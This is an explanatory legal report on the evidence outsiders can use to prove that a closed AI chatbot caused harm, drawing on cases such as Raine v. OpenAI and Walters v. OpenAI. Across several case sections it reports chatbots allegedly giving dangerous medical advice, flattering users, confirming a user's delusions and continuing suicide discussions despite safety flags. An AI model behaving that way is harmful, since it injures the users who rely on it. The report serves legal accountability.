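# What evidence outsiders can produce to prove a closed AI model caused harm

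## What must be proved and who holds the evidence

In US civil law, a person who claims that an AI system caused harm normally bears the burden of proof, which means producing evidence for every part of the claim and persuading a judge or jury of it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the training data and the internal records, so the claimant must prove a case about a system that only the opponent can fully inspect. Courts faced versions of this problem before chatbots existed, in disputes over drugs, forensic software and automated decisions about welfare benefits, and they now apply much of that older law to AI.

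Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen for a bad back. The chatbot's answer is that two weeks of ibuprofen is safe. She takes the pills for ten days, her kidneys fail, and she spends a month in hospital. She has her medical file, a pharmacy receipt and, if she saved it, the conversation. The company that runs the chatbot has its own log, the version of the model that produced the answer, the model's hidden instructions, and the results of any tests its staff ran on questions about drug interactions.

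In court, the plaintiff must prove her claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal trials, but it applies to each element of the claim separately. Excellent medical records therefore cannot make up for having no evidence of what the company did.

### The elements of a claim

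A person who sues for negligence must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Courts often take the standard of care from a profession such as medicine or law, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *Built to Blame*. It is not obvious which profession would set the standard for a general-purpose chatbot. People may ask such a chatbot health questions even where nobody specifically promotes it for that use, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

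In a strict product liability claim, she would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to show that the chatbot was a defective product, either because of its design or because the company failed to warn of a danger. U.S. law has not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, as Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. In May 2025, however, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling a game-changer, though the court decided only that the family could continue with the case. The European Union's revised product liability directive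 expressly treats software as a product and includes presumptions that ease the claimant's burden of proof. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026.

The legal theory a plaintiff chooses affects which evidence matters. Companies often answer a complaint about a chatbot's words by arguing that the words are protected expression. To avoid that argument, as the law firm K&L Gates describes in *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly challenge the design of the deployed system, including its guardrails, defaults, handling of users in crisis, and marketing. This may well be sound pleading, but it makes the evidence harder to obtain, because a saved conversation shows the chatbot's words, while the design choices and rejected alternatives are in the company's files. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would ease this difficulty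 by bringing into negligence law a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, where a court can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the exact flaw.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that US judges consult, separates general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it did so in a particular person). In the ibuprofen case, both questions apply to the chatbot's effect on the woman's decision to take the pills and to the pills' effect on her kidneys. It is well established that ibuprofen can injure the kidneys of people on certain blood-pressure drugs. Whether a chatbot's reassurance leads people to take a drug they would otherwise have avoided is a question about behaviour. The company will say that this woman would have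 taken the pills anyway, or that dehydration or an older kidney disease injured her kidneys. She does not have to rule out every other contributing cause. California courts, for example, ask in negligence cases whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Real cases already resemble this one. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in a California court in July 2026, according to CBS News's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) nearly killed him. His lawyers list eight causes of action, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged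 Him From Seeking Medical Care*. The complaint also includes an allegation about specific causation that many complaints will lack. According to FindLaw, a doctor who treated Winters allegedly blamed the embolism on his immobility during the rest regimen that ChatGPT had recommended. This has not been proved, and OpenAI will be able to question the doctor.

Strong medical evidence doesn't establish what output a patient received from a model. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes another patient, a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and his psychosis improved as the doctors treated the poisoning. This is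 strong evidence that bromide made him ill. But the doctors had no access to his conversation log, and they write that they will never know with certainty what output he received. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes his account more believable, but it doesn't establish which answer he received or whether that answer described bromide as suitable for cleaning but not for eating.

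Other claims have different elements. In a disparate impact claim, a type of discrimination claim, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent but must identify a policy, show a statistical disparity between groups, and connect the two. A copyright plaintiff must show that they own a work and that it was copied. The dispute then often moves to fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence. A defamation plaintiff must show that a false statement of fact about them reached someone else and injured their reputation, and that whoever published it was at least partly at fault. A screenshot may prove the false statement, but fault again depends on what the company knew and did.

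### The stages of a US lawsuit

A plaintiff in a US civil case needs more evidence at each stage. The complaint, which comes first, needs no proof but must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for facts they believe but cannot yet verify. A state government may have to do the same. The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI uses the phrase when it alleges that the company generates millions of dollars.

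The defendant can then file a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of litigation over AI and older automated systems, describes two cases with different outcomes at this stage. In the first, Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used screening software from the company Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Although Mobley had seen nothing of the software's internals, the court found in July 2024 that the speed and pattern of the rejections made automated screening on protected characteristics plausible, and let his disparate impact claims proceed.

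Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that the platform's algorithm had recommended to the girl. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2022 under Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeals court revived it in August 2024. By then the parties had spent years arguing over how the law should classify a recommendation algorithm, and nobody outside TikTok had examined how this one ranked videos. OpenAI has raised a different objection at the same stage in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether it had a duty is a question of law, but what a company could have known about a user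 depends heavily on its logs and monitoring, which a plaintiff does not normally see until the next stage.

That stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the material must be relevant and the demand proportional to the needs of the case. Judges can also divide discovery into phases, as one did in *Huskey v. State Farm*. Two Black homeowners had brought that suit, citing a survey of about 800 policyholders in which Black claimants were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. The first phase was limited to identifying the insurer's automated tools. It yielded some 14,700 pages and confirmed that there were nearly two dozen tools, but it produced no data on individual claims and did not show whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. State Farm then asked the court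 to decide, on that record alone, whether the case could continue as a class action (one suit on behalf of many people). The court refused in June 2025 and ordered the second phase.

The next ruling is usually on expert testimony, because plaintiffs usually need a specialist to explain technical evidence. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the specialist, mainly by assessing how reliable the method is, but can also exclude the specialist on procedural grounds. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a suit over software that wrongly accused thousands of people in Michigan of unemployment fraud, the court excluded the plaintiffs' expert on algorithms, Christian Sandvig, without assessing the quality of his analysis. The plaintiffs had named him only to rebut the defence's witnesses and had not filed the full report that the rules require.

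At summary judgment, the judge can end the case without a trial if no real dispute remains over an important fact. Allegations no longer count, and a plaintiff who lacks evidence on one essential point can lose. In June 2025, thirteen authors who had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books lost on fair use at this stage. The judge found the training highly transformative and held that the authors had not shown harm to the market for their work.

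Few cases reach trial. *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, over a tool that screened prospective tenants for criminal records, took from 2018 to November 2022 to get through one, and after a 2026 appeals ruling there was no judgment against CoreLogic on any claim. No court order could have filled one gap in the plaintiffs' evidence, because CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants who matched a criminal record, so the figures needed to compare all applicants by race did not exist. Settlement is more common than trial. It ends the search for evidence, and whatever the plaintiffs have not yet seen stays with the company.

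### Plaintiffs, auditors and regulators

A plaintiff has to explain one past event and can compel the other side to produce evidence, but only after surviving the motion to dismiss. Independent auditors have no such power and must work through the public product or whatever access the company grants, but they can study thousands of cases and need not prove that anyone was injured. Regulators can sometimes demand data before a product reaches the market. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, contrasts this kind of review, which relies on aggregate data about risks and benefits, with the liability suits that injured people bring afterwards. A regulator or attorney general who sues takes on much the same burden as any other plaintiff.

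People in these roles can supply one another with evidence. In the Michigan unemployment affair, the state's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 fraud determinations and found that 93% involved no fraud. No single claimant could have produced that figure, and a federal appeals court used it in the claimants' favour. But the figure covers the system as a whole, so showing that a particular person was among the 93% still requires that person's file.

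### Levels of access

Researchers who audit AI systems sort an outsider's access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. White-box access also exposes the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which measure how a small change inside the model would change the result). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) explain that white-box access allows stronger attacks on the model, closer study of how it reaches its answers, and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). They also define outside-the-box access, which covers the documentation, code, training data, deployment details and findings of internal evaluations.

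Papers define "white-box access" differently. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) includes input data in it and describes "shades of gray" below it, such as access to the model with only part of the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) states that white-box access typically excludes the training data. A lawyer who asks for "white-box access" without listing the items is likely to face a dispute over what the term covers.

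Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and the results are sure to reflect how that system would behave in practice. This is a fair point about auditing a current product, but it holds for an injured person only if the same system is still running. After the family of a man who died of an overdose sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's drug advice, the company said the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Outsiders cannot learn how that version behaved by querying the current ChatGPT.

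The woman in the ibuprofen case would also do better to ask first for the outside-the-box material, which matters more than the weights for proving breach and defect. The weights might help an expert reproduce the answer, but they contain no record of whether staff knew that the model gave bad advice on drug interactions, or what a warning would have cost. K&L Gates therefore expects test results, monitoring signals and change histories to remain central in discovery.

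### The privatization of proof

Cen and colleagues try to explain why plaintiffs in AI cases so often fail to get such material. They examined thirteen cases or groups of cases, ranging from teacher evaluation in Houston to visa decisions in Canada and copyright suits against Meta and OpenAI. They started with cases they knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations in both directions and used AI-assisted legal search tools. Because many of the relevant rulings are in unpublished orders deep in court dockets, and most AI suits have no final judgment yet, they also included older disputes over simpler software. A collection built this way leans towards cases in which access was disputed, so it can show how the difficulty arises but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

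The authors derive seven asymmetries between the parties from these cases. The most familiar is access to the model itself. The developer can run any version it has kept, while an outsider could build a replacement only at enormous cost. Data includes the pre-training and fine-tuning material, the human feedback, and the benchmarks the company used for testing. The authors use "documentation" to mean records of design decisions and of what the organisation knew. Outsiders can rarely infer these from the model's behaviour, and companies guard them most closely because they reveal so much. Logs record what the system did in use.

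The other three get less attention, which Cen and colleagues think is a mistake. Without expertise, a plaintiff cannot word a precise request for documents or rebut a technical excuse. Compute, or processing power, limits how many tests an expert can run. Infrastructure is the tooling needed to search a huge dataset. A plaintiff who wins a copy of the data but lacks these three may be hardly better off.

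These asymmetries make the plaintiff's task circular. To obtain access, the plaintiff must show why the evidence is relevant and necessary, but the facts that would show this are often in the evidence itself. The company can reply that general descriptions of the system are enough, that its own validation studies settle the matter, or that a human made the real decision. If the plaintiff overcomes those objections, the company can still cite secrecy, privacy and cost. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", in which a private party controls the evidence, demands a justification for access to it, and withholds the information needed to provide one.

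In discovery, Mobley's lawyers asked for the data that Workday had used to check its matching tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no evaluation data existed. The lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. The lawyers also sought records of who had applied for jobs and who had advanced. Workday said that the records belonged to the employers, and the employers sent the lawyers back to Workday, which stored them on its servers.

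The companies' objections have some merit, though. A training recipe can lose much of its value once a competitor learns it, and Meta has said that it withholds the mix of data behind Llama 2 for competitive reasons. A federal judge took trade secrets seriously even while ruling for the Houston teachers, whose school district had used secret scores in deciding whom to dismiss. He wrote that the proper remedy was to strike down the policy and leave the secrets intact. That remedy works against a public body with constitutional duties, but it offers little to someone injured by a private company's chatbot.

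Privacy may be the strongest objection. A demand for chat logs can reach the conversations of millions of people who have no part in the suit and who told the chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Cen and colleagues observe that OpenAI has itself used such conversations as training data, which makes the objection less convincing when OpenAI raises it. But users who accepted this did not agree to let opposing lawyers read their chats.

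Cost is harder to judge from outside, because the company usually supplies the estimate. Michigan's unemployment agency estimated that just reviewing contractors' emails for legal privilege would cost $1.5 million, but the court did not accept the estimate as a reason to withhold the emails. The agency also proposed to produce claimants' records by printing them screen by screen and scanning the pages. Opposing lawyers said that a single database query would be enough.

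All three objections rest on the rule against "fishing expeditions", which are demands for documents from a plaintiff who has no particular reason to think they contain anything useful. Without such a rule, anyone could force a competitor to open its files by alleging an injury. The federal rules once extended discovery to material "reasonably calculated" to lead to evidence, but now require discovery to be proportionate. Cen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Linda Mullenix, who says this change can protect a poorer party from being outspent, but warns that it can also give a rich defendant an excuse to withhold evidence as too expensive to produce. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges that would tie access to the minimum a plaintiff needs to reproduce the elements of the claim.

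Outsiders are also less shut out from the evidence than the phrase "privatization of proof" suggests. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, one of the thirteen, disabled people in Idaho obtained the training data, the variable weights and the individual inputs and outputs of the tool that had cut their care budgets. That tool was a fairly simple statistical model held by the government, so the case is little guide to what a court would order from the maker of a frontier chatbot. Mobley and the State Farm plaintiffs are more relevant because they faced private companies and got as far as discovery. They had no inside information when they filed, only the time stamps on Mobley's rejections and the State Farm homeowners' survey.

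## The user's own conversation record

People who sue over a chatbot's words usually start with better evidence than Mobley's time stamps, because the exchange was in writing and their account normally keeps a copy. Before discovery, this transcript is often a claimant's only direct evidence of how the model behaved.

### How claimants get a transcript

The simplest way to get the record is to use the export function in the user's account. ChatGPT users can request an export from the settings menu, and OpenAI then sends them a link to an archive that contains a readable page and a structured data file. The data file is the better evidence because it includes the time of each message and the alternative branches that form when a user edits a prompt or asks for a new answer. A screenshot shows only the branch on the screen, and it is easy to fake because anyone can change the text of a web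 page in their browser before taking the picture. The export leaves out conversations that the user deleted earlier, and it covers only one account.

If the user has died or is too ill to help, relatives often have to search the user's phones and computers. These may hold screenshots, notifications and fragments of conversations that are no longer in the account. A forensic examiner can make an exact copy of a device's data and calculate a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the copy.

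Users can also request their records under data-protection law. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. California gives its residents a similar right, with a 45-day deadline. Such a request may yield more than an export does, since a risk score attached to someone's account is arguably personal data too. However, the company can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or other people's information. The EU regulation does not cover the dead, so a bereaved family will usually need a different legal basis.

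A claimant who is already suing the developer can demand the log in discovery. Someone who is suing another person, such as an abusive former partner, would have to send the developer a subpoena, a formal order to a person or company outside the suit to hand over evidence. The woman in the ibuprofen case can start without either. She should export her whole account at once, because a screenshot of only the bad answer would let the company ask what came before it.

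### Authentication and hearsay

A party offering a transcript in court must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the transcript is what the party claims it is. The threshold is low, and a user can often meet it by testifying that these are the messages she sent and received. Since 2017, the federal rules have also let a technician certify in writing, instead of testifying live, that a reliable process produced the record or that the hash of a copy matches the original.

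Proving who was typing is often harder. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors relied on a printed profile page from a Russian social network. The page had the defendant's name, photograph and work history, but nothing showed that he had created it, and the appeals court threw out his conviction. A family that shares one chatbot account could face a similar objection. The content of the messages will often show who wrote them, because few other people would know the details a user mentions about their school, illness or relatives.

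In a chatbot case, the parties may dispute whether the model wrote the replies attributed to it, a question that seldom arose in older messaging cases. Character.AI, the service in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, let users edit a character's messages. After Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, the company's head of trust and safety said that the user had rewritten some replies to make them explicit and had written the most graphic ones himself. An ordinary printout can't settle such a dispute, but the company's server records might if they include both the original reply and the edit.

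No jury decided who had written those lines, because Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia on undisclosed terms. The main thing later claimants can use from the case is an early ruling from May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes how the court rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. The transcript's value depended on this, since a ruling that the chatbot's output was protected speech could have defeated the claims however damaging the messages were.

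The rule against hearsay generally bars a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true, but it applies only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a satellite image was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. The same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot's reply. A claimant also rarely uses the reply to prove that what it says is true. The woman in the ibuprofen case, for example, wants to prove that the chatbot's answer was false and that she read it.

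The user's own messages are statements by a person and so can be hearsay, but courts often admit them to show the user's state of mind or what information the company's system had received. Defendants can also use them. Under section 1227 of California's Evidence Code, the hearsay rule does not exclude a dead person's statements when a defendant offers them against the family in a wrongful death suit, so a company sued by parents over a child's conversations is likely to quote the child's messages in its defense.

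### What the transcript leaves out

Even a complete and authentic transcript records only what the user could see. It may include the model's name, but one name covers many versions. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days, but users saw the same model name throughout. An expert who wants to reproduce an answer needs the exact version that produced it.

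The transcript also lacks the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company places ahead of the user's first message. These instructions can change how the model handles a medical question or a user in crisis. The model may also draw on memory, details saved from earlier conversations. Users can view some of these details, but the transcript does not show which ones the software supplied to the model. Two people could therefore send the same question and get different answers for reasons that neither transcript shows.

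For proving negligence, the most important records missing from a user's copy of a conversation are probably the safety flags. Companies run classifiers, programs that score messages for risks such as self-harm or violence, and send some flagged conversations to human reviewers. The user's copy normally contains neither the scores nor any note of what staff did about them. Without these records, a claimant can show that the user typed a warning sign but not that anyone at the company knew of it.

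### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his ChatGPT conversations when they searched his devices after his death. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, says OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" without the search.

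The complaint quotes the conversations at length and gives statistics about them. The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. They say Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. Its memory had allegedly stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline."

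If these figures are right, they are strong evidence of foreseeability, meaning that the company could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Missing hundreds of remarks over several months, from a user whose stored profile gave his age as 16, is much harder to explain than missing a single ambiguous one.

The flags are weaker evidence than they first appear. Of the 377 messages, only 181 had a confidence score above 50%, and only 23 scored above 90%. The lawyers also report that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's Moderation API. That score helps the family argue that the safeguard was defective, but it also lets OpenAI argue that its software raised no alarm about the photograph.

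OpenAI offers the Moderation API to outside developers, so anyone with a transcript can run the messages through it. A claimant without access to internal records can use the results to show that the company had a tool able to recognise the danger. But a score obtained afterwards does not prove that the software behind ChatGPT produced the same score at the time, or that an employee saw it. The lawyers also write that software that examines whole conversations for patterns "would have revealed" warning signs. This is an allegation that OpenAI could have detected the signs, and only the company's own records can show whether it did.

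Because the messages have dates, the lawyers could also compare them with OpenAI's public documents. They allege that on February 12, 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations." Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits the family's theory that the new rules kept him talking, but it would also fit if his condition was getting worse and he would have written more under the old rules too.

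A second document, a post OpenAI published on the day the family sued, is more helpful to them. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might point a user to a hotline at first but later give an answer that violates those safeguards. The length of Adam's transcript therefore matters as well as its content. The post does not show when OpenAI learned of the problem, so the family must find that out through discovery.

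In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also pointed to his statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. It blamed misuse as well, citing terms of service that bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid its use for self-harm.

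The misuse argument looks like the weakest of these. Under product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring the terms of service is highly foreseeable. Adam's history is a more serious obstacle for the family because it offers another explanation for his death. The hundred referrals could help either side, since they show that a safeguard worked many times but also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger without ending the conversation.

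OpenAI also wrote, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the family's original complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context," and that it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. With thousands of chats, both the complaint and OpenAI's answer have to be selective. The count of 1,275 mentions of suicide may well include replies that urged Adam to call a suicide hotline, and the count of 100 referrals leaves out what followed each one.

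The best reply to a charge of selective quotation is to produce the whole log. When one side introduces an excerpt, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side require any further part needed for fairness, and California has a similar rule. With the whole log, an expert could classify every reply by the same criteria, and the other side could check the work. OpenAI reported that by December 17, 2025, the Raines had moved toward fuller disclosure by choosing to keep only part of the transcripts under seal. Disclosure can be painful, because the full record may expose what a dead child wrote about parents, siblings and friends.

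No case has reached a verdict on these arguments. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine and twelve other suits proceed together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers claims filed in Los Angeles and San Francisco. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often omit relevant facts.

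*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026). The litigation could last for years, but coordination should at least spare each family from fighting separately for the same internal records.

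### When someone else had the conversation

The Raines had their son's devices, but a person injured by a chatbot user often has nothing comparable. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had posted some of his ChatGPT conversations online, and his mother's estate used them when it sued OpenAI that December. The estate alleges that the chatbot's replies confirmed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him.

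Fortune (2025) reported that these public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother, and the estate says that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history. Outsiders can't easily assess the case because the missing conversations might include a discussion of violence, which would greatly strengthen the claim, or repeated advice to see a doctor, which would help OpenAI. The public chats are also only the ones Soelberg chose to post while he was delusional.

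Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed it to proceed alongside the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both estates need the same log, but Soelberg's may get it more easily because it may be able to consent to disclosure on his behalf, which a victim's estate cannot do. The highest court in Massachusetts held in 2017, in a dispute over a dead man's Yahoo emails, that an estate's representative can give that consent for the user.

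Courts can order a company to hand over chat logs quickly when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco court ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order came from an emergency hearing about a continuing threat, so plaintiffs in ordinary injury suits may not get logs as quickly.

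The parties to a lawsuit may have chat logs that no one else can read. Victims, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California after 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the media had already published many of the conversations. She ordered the logs released on December 8 with narrow redactions.

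OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Corley noted that the police had not asked for sealing and that the province opposed it. She also declined to redact passages with potentially sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the cases was how the chatbot responded to a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems.

Corley's finding on the Stored Communications Act may matter more to future claimants. This 1986 law restricts when a provider may disclose the contents of users' electronic communications, and email and social media companies have long relied on it to resist subpoenas in civil suits. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT. One plausible argument that it does not is that an email provider carries messages between people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to the company's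 own system. But Corley was ruling on whether to seal documents already before the court, so she did not have to decide whether a stranger can subpoena a user's logs. Another judge could disagree with her after fuller argument.

The Tumbler Ridge cases also show that one account's history can leave out important evidence. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using ChatGPT. An export from the second account would omit the conversations that led to the ban. Neither account's export would show why OpenAI did not alert the police. Altman has apologised for that failure, which is probably as important to a negligence claim as anything the chatbot wrote.

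### A false answer that proved too little

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the claimant had a transcript containing an undisputed falsehood and still lost. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the court granted summary judgment to OpenAI on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

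The first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. The rest of the conversation helped OpenAI on this point. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link he provided and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Riehl had also seen OpenAI's general disclaimers about errors, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. A screenshot of the accusation alone would have left out most of this evidence.

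The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut the company's expert, who described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. The transcript could not supply this evidence, because it showed the error but not what OpenAI had done to prevent it. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability.

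The third was damages, because Walters conceded in his deposition (testimony under oath before trial) that he had suffered no actual harm. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the suit terrible and cautions that such a weak case offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable. He also points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. The ruling doesn't go quite that far, because it depends on what this particular reader knew. Someone who believed a false accusation and refused to hire the person accused would be a much better witness.

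### What would have happened without the chatbot

The woman in the ibuprofen case is better placed than Walters, because she acted on the answer and was injured. Her transcript shows when she asked and that the chatbot replied that the drug was safe. If her pharmacy receipt shows a later time, the two records together support reliance, meaning she acted because of the advice. Her questions may also support foreseeability, since she told the chatbot she took tablets for high blood pressure.

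To prove causation, however, she must rebut the argument that she would have taken the pills anyway, and no transcript records what would have happened if the chatbot had answered correctly or not at all. Causation is even harder to prove in the suicide cases, where existing danger may be the reason a person confides in a chatbot. More conversation about suicide could be a cause of worsening illness, a result of it, or both, and medical evidence has to address that question. A federal court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million user logs in a copyright case, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Samples like this might show whether a reply was typical, but not how it affected one person.

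Some transcripts come close to showing what the user would have done without the answer, because users explain their decisions as they make them. If the woman had written that she was going to put up with the pain but would now buy ibuprofen since it was safe, a jury could reasonably conclude that the answer changed her mind. If she had written that she had already taken two pills that morning, that would suggest it had not.

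## Tests run on the live model from outside

A saved conversation records one answer to one person, and the company can dismiss it as a freak result. If the model is still running, an outsider can ask it the same question hundreds of times and count the bad answers. This takes only black-box access, so anyone with an account can try it. For the woman in the ibuprofen case, a high count would support her claim that the chatbot was defective, since a recurring failure is hard to attribute to chance. It would also help her prove foreseeability, because if her expert could find the problem in an afternoon, the company's staff could have found it before she did.

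### Designing the test

The tester should define a harmful answer in writing before sending the first prompt. In the ibuprofen case, an answer might count as harmful if it tells someone who has mentioned blood-pressure tablets that the drug is safe, without warning about the kidneys or suggesting they ask a pharmacist. A tester who settles the definition after reading the answers can adjust it, even unintentionally, until the result suits the client.

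How a study defines failure can more than double the failure rate it reports. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers to election questions from six AI models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. They graded the replies to ordinary voter questions against full, correct answers they had written from official sources. In English, 29% of these replies fell short of the written answers. More than half of those gave the right core answer but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline. Only 12% of the English replies to these questions were outdated or wrong.

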